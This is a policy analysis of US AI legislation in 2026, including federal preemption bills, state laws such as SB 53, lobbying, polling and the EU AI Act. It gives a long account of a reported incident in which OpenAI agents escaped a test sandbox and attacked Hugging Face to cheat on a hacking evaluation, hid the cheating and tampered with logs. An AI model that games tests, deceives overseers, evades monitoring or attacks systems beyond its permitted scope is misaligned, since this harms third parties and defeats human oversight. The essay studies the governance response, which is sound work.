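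OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, proposed a similar exchange that week. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI's plan, which the company called "reverse federalism", would write the state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. A company that already has to publish a safety plan in California loses little if Congress requires one too, and it gains protection from laws the next 47 legislatures might pass. Carmakers made much the same calculation in the 1960s.

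Seven weeks later Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which he had worked on with Trahan. It was stronger, with an emergency power to suspend models, and its preemption covered only transparency, audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent AI audits, praised the narrower preemption and the strong auditing provisions. Policy-feedback theory predicts such support from auditors, though AVERI had wanted audits before any law required them.

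*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, points out that the bill also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. Without them, an employee could be fired for reporting a danger through the bill's own confidential channel.

In 2026, senators were discussing a legal duty for AI developers to take reasonable steps against catastrophic harm. A Senate aide and a lobbyist said in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking those steps. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state laws. More than a dozen groups, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote to the Senate on September 16 asking for binding standards and a federal minimum that states could exceed.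 The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

By December the bargain had changed again. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November, without Obernolte as a formal partner. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and later released a draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three proposals would preempt stronger state laws.

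| Date | Federal proposal | Duties for frontier developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Moratorium | None | Blocked for ten years |
| December 2025 | Executive order | None | Lawsuits and pressure through funding |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Safety plans, incident reports, outside checks | Overridden for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | The same, plus emergency orders | Overridden on the subjects it covers |
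| September 2026 | Senate talks | Duty of care, power to block models | Overridden |
| November–December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR | Outside or government testing, power to block models | Stronger laws survive |

State laws seem to have pushed Congress both toward and away from regulating AI, but at different times and to different degrees. They gave companies a reason to seek preemption, and they gave Congress a text to copy when preemption alone failed. The 99–1 vote had shown that senators would not cancel state rules without getting something in return. After that, anyone who wanted preemption had to offer federal duties that at least matched those in the state laws.

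The state laws explain much less of what happened after June. California's law did not change between June and December, yet federal bills became far stronger and gave up preemption. New evidence of danger is a better explanation. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Trahan attributed her interest in the June draft to Mythos, an Anthropic AI system, and the September letter cites a summer of incidents in which groups of AI agents escaped control. In the model, p, the perceived chance of catastrophe, had risen. The state laws may have made Congress respond more readily to that evidence, but every member saw the same incidents and the same state laws, so there is no comparison group to test this.

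None of the bills has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the original FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, and it went no further. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

### A power to stop a model

The emergency provisions are the closest these texts come to a large-scale response, and no enacted state law contains any. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent organisation to assess them continuously. If the organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final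 order could last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation, or $450 million for a single violation over the first 45 days.

"Imminent catastrophic risk" builds on the catastrophic risk that California required companies to write plans about, so a definition written for those plans would become the trigger for a halt. The definition would also limit when a halt could be ordered, because the danger has to involve a single incident of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, by one of three listed routes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading control. A model that deceived its developer for months might count as a critical safety incident without meeting the test for an order.

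The FRONTIER Act would lower C a good deal, because the secretary could act without waiting for a vote. It would also make some action harder, because a developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary has to justify the order, and no other federal official could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 came after researchers got around the safeguards on its Fable 5 model, and members of Congress quoted by The Next Web called that use of export-control law awkward. The act would replace such improvised orders with a clearer power that is easier to challenge.

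The SAFE AI Act goes further. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" and calls the bill a floor for the states. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, hold models to government standards and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. That limit could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The power to stop models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months. During that time, the secretary could stop a model but would lack most of the evaluators who could identify which models to stop.

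MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model is released, which is a form of licensing. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the executive branch took large-scale action before Congress had passed even a reporting law, so an early federal statute was not needed.

A weak federal law might still prevent stronger ones from passing. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, that it arguably made it legally harder to block a dangerous model than existing law did, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules. The stronger bills of November and December don't refute this warning about the effects of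 enacting the draft, because Congress did not enact it.

### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

Early AI laws provoked organised opposition. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes congressional Republicans and the AI lobby as determined to override California's law and others modelled on it. In August 2025, investors and executives, including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised about $125 million that year to support candidates who favour light, national regulation.

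Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. This looks like the backlash in the expected-cost model, in which a first law doubles K. A legislator in another state could easily conclude that sponsoring an AI bill would bring a million-dollar campaign against them. But early advertisements against Bores attacked his past work for the data company Palantir and the company's contracts with immigration authorities. If the industry had expected voters to dislike AI regulation, the advertisements would presumably have mentioned it.

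The fund's opponents also organised. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. So the laws, or the fight over them, created well-funded supporters of regulation as well as opponents, though the supporters had much less money.

Wiener also ran for Congress in 2026. Neither candidate's race is a good test of how voters feel about AI laws, because both ran in heavily Democratic districts against well-known rivals, and candidates who sponsor prominent laws differ from other candidates in many ways. A better test would compare how often legislators who voted for and against the same bill in similar districts kept their seats. There isn't enough data for that yet, with only three state laws and one election since most of them passed.

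Politicians' behaviour afterwards is more informative. In December essays for Transformer, the newsletter Hashim edits, Trahan argued that Democrats should not wait until 2028 to deliver the AI safeguards voters want, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, urged Republicans to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Neither treated AI regulation as a subject to avoid. However, their attention to voters may be due more to AI's growing unpopularity than to any law, and Transformer forecasts that AI money in the 2028 campaign will far exceed the amount in the midterms.

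### Did demand for regulation fall?

If early laws substitute for later ones, people should want less new regulation once they have some. National polls show no such drop in demand. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 52 percent in 2023, 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, before SB 53 became law, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if development slowed. After three states had passed laws, the sponsors of a 2026 bill to require an off switch cited 86 percent support, and a poll for Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown.

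These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The polls used different questions, so the change from 80 to 86 percent does not show a trend, and sponsors tend to cite the polls they like. The new laws may also have satisfied some of the demand for regulation without the polls showing it, if incidents in 2026 raised that demand by more than the laws reduced it. Most Americans have probably never heard of SB 53, so their answers may reveal little about its effect.

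Campaigners and officials, who do know about the law, also show little sign of complacency. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September, several of which had supported the state laws, asked for mandatory standards because they thought transparency alone fell short. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and say it should not be the final chapter. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), which represents technology companies, reported that both parties in the states remained interested in AI rules. CCIA has a reason to stress how fast regulation is spreading, since it wants Congress to restrain that spread, but its members also have to pay lawyers to track the rules.

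The New York and Illinois laws can't show whether an early law makes later action easier, because neither state had a frontier law before. A legislature that copies its neighbour may simply be catching up. Shipan and Volden found that local smoking laws could reduce the pressure on state legislatures to act. The equivalent here would be Congress leaving AI to the states, which it had not done. California will be a better test, because its legislators have already passed SB 53 and would have to decide that it is not enough before acting again.

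There is also some sign that moderate rules have become more accepted. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for AI, whereas similar organisations fought SB 1047 in 2024. But the institute prefers transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and that reason supports stopping at SB 53 as much as it supports building on it.

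### Europe's earlier and broader law

The European Union started earlier and went further. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the proposal barely covered general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators added a chapter on them, and the act became law in 2024. Because a bill was already pending, Europe could respond to ChatGPT within about a year, much as American legislators added a safety review to the pending drug bill after the poisonings of 1937.

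The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. The maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. No American state has a comparable power, though the Commission's does not extend to stopping training.

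CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus between American and foreign rules on published safety frameworks, despite a general political turn away from regulation. Some of that agreement came from the companies. Several leading developers signed a European code of practice in 2025 that called for such frameworks, so they had already promised much of what SB 53 required when Newsom signed it. K was low because the law required little that was new, so its low value is not evidence of how those companies would respond to a halt.

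The older parts of the act have fared worse. Duties for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026. After companies complained about the burden, and with technical standards unfinished, the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. Passing the law early did not protect its most expensive provisions from delay. The EU did not postpone the chapter on general-purpose models, which applies to far fewer companies and which the Commission had already built an AI Office to run.

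## How governments responded to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, a serious AI incident occurred in a state that already had a frontier AI law. While OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, a large group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated test environment. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to cheat on the test. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

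California's SB 53 had been in force since January, while Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. The break-in is therefore the closest case to the situation in which early laws are supposed to help. It became public without any mandatory report, so SB 53 probably had little effect on p, the perceived chance of catastrophe. If the law affected the response, it did so mostly by changing the threshold for government action.

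### From the disclosure to the lawsuits

Members of Congress reacted within days. By July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which also includes a power to suspend models, reached House committees the same day. The sponsors could hardly have written either bill in two days, so both were probably drafted earlier, which fits Kingdon's account of solutions waiting for a policy window.

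The next House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, was milder. Introduced on September 3 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, it would give a federal standards agency a year to write security standards for AI agents. According to Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, most organisations would not have to follow the standards, but the bill would push companies seeking federal contracts to meet them. Sabin described Washington as slow to respond and noted that American officials spent that week urging other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to AI.

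A week later, two senators demanded information from OpenAI. Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a subcommittee on disaster management, wanted internal messages and technical records by October 1. He complained that outside investigators had seen too little of what led to the attack (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies see the information they would need to assess its models.

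That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the most drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Representative Greg Casar would sponsor in the House. The bill would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). A November article in Reason adds that it would outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

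Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government would let AI agents operate unchecked when it restricts the internet so tightly. Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. The law professor Paul Ohm said that existing laws on negligence, defective products and deceptive practices might already apply, but that relying on them would produce a lot of confusing case law.

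| Date in 2026 | Days after OpenAI's announcement | Action | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 23 | 2 | AI Kill Switch Act | Federal bill |
| September 3 | 44 | Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal bill |
| September 9 | 50 | Rules on who may audit AI in California | Enacted state law |
| September 10 | 51 | Hawley and Van Hollen press OpenAI for information | Senate inquiries |
| September | About 50 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Federal bill |
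| September 29 | 70 | A nonprofit sues OpenAI | Private lawsuit |
| September 30 | 71 | Hearing on "rogue AI" | Senate inquiry |
| November 16 | 118 | California sues OpenAI | State lawsuit |

None of the federal bills has become law. The two California audit laws set criteria for organisations that verify AI systems and require the state to create a register of auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither law limits what a company may train. Legislators introduced both bills in early 2025, so the break-in may have helped them pass but can't have prompted them.

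### Which laws officials used

SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the New York and Illinois laws define the term identically. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, worked through the definition. It covers four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm, which the break-in had not caused on the necessary scale. The fourth has three conditions:

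- The model must use deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It must do so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.
- The incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguably met. OpenAI had designed the test to make its models hack, but not to make them escape and attack a real company. The third looked hardest to meet, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. They concluded that the law arguably did not require a report. The case for deception later became stronger at the Senate hearing, when Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

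KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said more firmly that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state also concluded that OpenAI did not owe a report. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A court might read the law differently.

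An earlier version of SB 53 might have covered the break-in. A 2025 bill analysis by the California State Assembly lists late amendments that made some kinds of incident reportable only if they caused actual harm. The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

The narrower wording may have prevented the state from getting an early warning. OpenAI had detected irregular activity by its agents in May. If the law had covered that activity, and the company had recognised it as reportable by May 31, the 15-day deadline would have fallen by June 15, a month before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

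SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether developers used them to warn officials about escaping agents. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

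The public learned about the break-in by other means. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and OpenAI then published its own account. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission, but only for the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. Reuters, not regulators, revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May.

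California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and issued a subpoena a month later, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Sues OpenAI Over Rogue AI Agent Hacks* (2026). His power to investigate did not depend on SB 53. He also had a 2025 agreement with OpenAI, which had made binding safety commitments in return for his allowing it to restructure. One commitment was an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico.

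Bonta sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), which announced the suit, accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California has defined public nuisance by statute since 1872, and its unfair competition law dates back to the 1930s. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit that sued in September, used a 1987 law against unauthorised access to computers.

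On the public record, California relied on older law, and none of the known facts came from SB 53's incident-reporting requirement. The record does not fully settle whether SB 53 contributed to the lawsuit. Neither Barmann nor The San Francisco Focal names it as a ground, but the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so a complaint under it can rest on a violation of another statute.

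The duty to follow a published safety plan is the most likely candidate. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking that duty when it released an earlier model. Bonta could make a similar argument about the break-in if OpenAI had promised safeguards it did not use. Even then, SB 53 would not be the only source of those promises, because OpenAI published a safety framework before the law existed.

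### OpenAI's pauses and the absence of a government halt

OpenAI twice paused some of its work. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller ones continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The pause did not affect research or customer products. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Anthropic also briefly paused training on its most powerful models.

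No government ordered these pauses, and the companies could end them at any time. The pauses may still have influenced governments. A company that stops a training run makes a halt look more practical, which lowers C, the cost of acting. It may also convince officials that it has the danger under control, which would lower r because a government order would avert less harm. But a voluntary pause does not restrain competitors. One Google DeepMind employee said the August pause had not changed their mind about the need for government intervention, because only the leading companies were in a position to slow down.

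In a large-scale response, the federal government could have ordered OpenAI to stop training the unreleased model involved in the attack until the company could contain it. Congress could have required a licence for large training runs, or a court could have stopped the hacking tests. In August, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding that OpenAI stop those tests immediately, but they did not order it to.

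As of December 5, 2026, the break-in had not produced a large-scale government response. The Trump administration informally controls which models companies release, which might count as licensing, but the break-in happened during testing, before any release. The June order that restricted access to Anthropic's models came before the break-in. At the end of September, AI executives met President Trump and endorsed self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

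California's lawsuit could still lead to a direct constraint, because Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI stop its riskiest activities. If a judge prohibited some kinds of testing until the company had better safeguards, California would have restricted AI development through a nuisance law that predates computers, though the order would bind only OpenAI.

### Eight criteria for an effective warning shot

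Some advocates of a halt to AI development have proposed eight criteria for predicting whether a warning shot will happen and lead to effective action. They grade each one pass, uncertain or fail. The table applies the same scale to the break-in.

| Criterion | The break-in | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Likely: the event is plausible | It happened | Pass |
| Timely: governments can still react | Governments can still find large training runs, but openly available models are only months behind | Uncertain |
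| Visceral: it makes a strong impression | It injured nobody and disrupted few people's lives | Fail |
| Sudden: it happens in a short time | The main facts came out within a week | Pass |
| Unexpected: it changes people's beliefs | It surprised many people, but experts had predicted something like it | Uncertain |
| Attribution: people blame AI | OpenAI said its models had done it | Pass |
| Backlash: people turn against further AI development | Some legislators wanted a pause, while others feared falling behind China | Uncertain |
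| Response available: a policy is ready and milder ones have failed | Bills were ready, but Congress had not tried milder measures | Uncertain |

The break-in was too abstract to frighten most people. The rogue agents had broken into a company that few voters had heard of, so California had to cite in its complaint the harm such agents might do to power grids, hospitals and banks. The attack also killed nobody, and state legislatures introduce more gun bills when a shooting kills more people.

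The surprise of the attack also had less effect than advocates might hope. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California had urged Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, calling the risks it addressed hypothetical. After the attack, two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna said regulation belonged at the federal level. Most of the others declined to comment or did not respond.

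Everyone agreed that AI agents had carried out the attack, but they disagreed about what had gone wrong. Bonta blamed a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same problem. That defence is a stronger argument for regulating the whole industry than Bonta's explanation, because if he is right, better management at one company might be enough.

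The attack also gave people a reason to build more capable AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expected persistent attacks from openly available models, many of them Chinese, and said defenders would need "really superior models" to fend them off. The incident also led him to support a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development.

The last criterion, whether governments have already tried the obvious mild policies and found them ineffective, is the most directly relevant to early laws. California had tried mandatory reporting, but a serious incident fell outside the requirement. Congress had tried nothing comparable, so voluntary standards and reporting rules still looked like reasonable first steps. A weak law that fails publicly can therefore make a strong one easier to pass, as the 1838 steamboat act may have done.

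Yet the legislators with the most experience of frontier AI laws did not demand a halt. In early September, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who come from the three states with such laws, called the break-in a "warning shot". KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they asked AI companies to agree on a safety pact. Wiener also wanted companies to slow down but did not call for a full pause, partly because anyone can already download many AI models. Sanders asked for much more, although Congress had no earlier AI law for him to build on.

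### What would probably have happened without SB 53

Without SB 53, the public would probably have learned about the break-in at about the same time. Hugging Face had already revealed the intrusion, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to explain its part. California could probably still have sued. Florida has no frontier law, yet it sued OpenAI on June 1, before the break-in, over harm to ChatGPT users. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims of negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, and the complaint by the Florida Attorney General's Office also alleges a public nuisance. Iowa and Pennsylvania have no frontier law either, and Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of states that pressed OpenAI over the attack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*,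 from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

There is some evidence that an early law can substitute for stronger action. When Mission Local asked about the vetoed SB 1047, Newsom's spokesperson answered that the governor had since signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated". Newsom had warned in 2024 that SB 1047 might give the public a false sense of security, but his office was now citing a law that had not covered the attack. Bonta still sued, however, so SB 53 evidently did not satisfy him.

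SB 53 also gave critics a specific text to improve. On August 21, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, asking California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. The request covered only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom signed it. Its request fits Herbert Lin's prediction that opponents would help improve a law once it was in force, though the attack had also given OpenAI a reason to look responsible.

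The request came ten days before the legislative session ended, and it does not appear to have succeeded. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises new laws on workers, health care, AI-generated content and gene synthesis, but mentions no change to SB 53.

The state laws probably affected the content of bills in Congress more than their timing. The FRONTIER Act borrowed its definitions from California's SB 53, so its sponsors had less to write. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would instead give the Department of Homeland Security a direct power, appeared just as quickly. Its sponsors might well have introduced it in July even if no state had passed a frontier AI law.

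A stronger early law might have changed more. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and has an obvious interest in defending it, believes it would have covered the break-in. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have brought state policy forward by about two years. The outside auditors it required might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment before the agents did, but the first audits would not have been due until 2026 and might have come too late.

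There is no way to observe how California would have responded without SB 53. Other states are poor comparisons because OpenAI is based in California and Bonta already had an agreement with the company. New York and Illinois don't provide a useful comparison either, since their frontier laws take effect only in January 2027.

The absence of a halt is also weak evidence against the value of early laws. Suppose a government with no early law would have a 5 percent chance of ordering a large-scale response to an incident like this, and an early law would double that chance to 10 percent. The government would then order no such response 90 percent of the time with the law and 95 percent of the time without it. Someone who had thought it equally likely that early laws have this effect or none should now put the odds at about 49 to 51.
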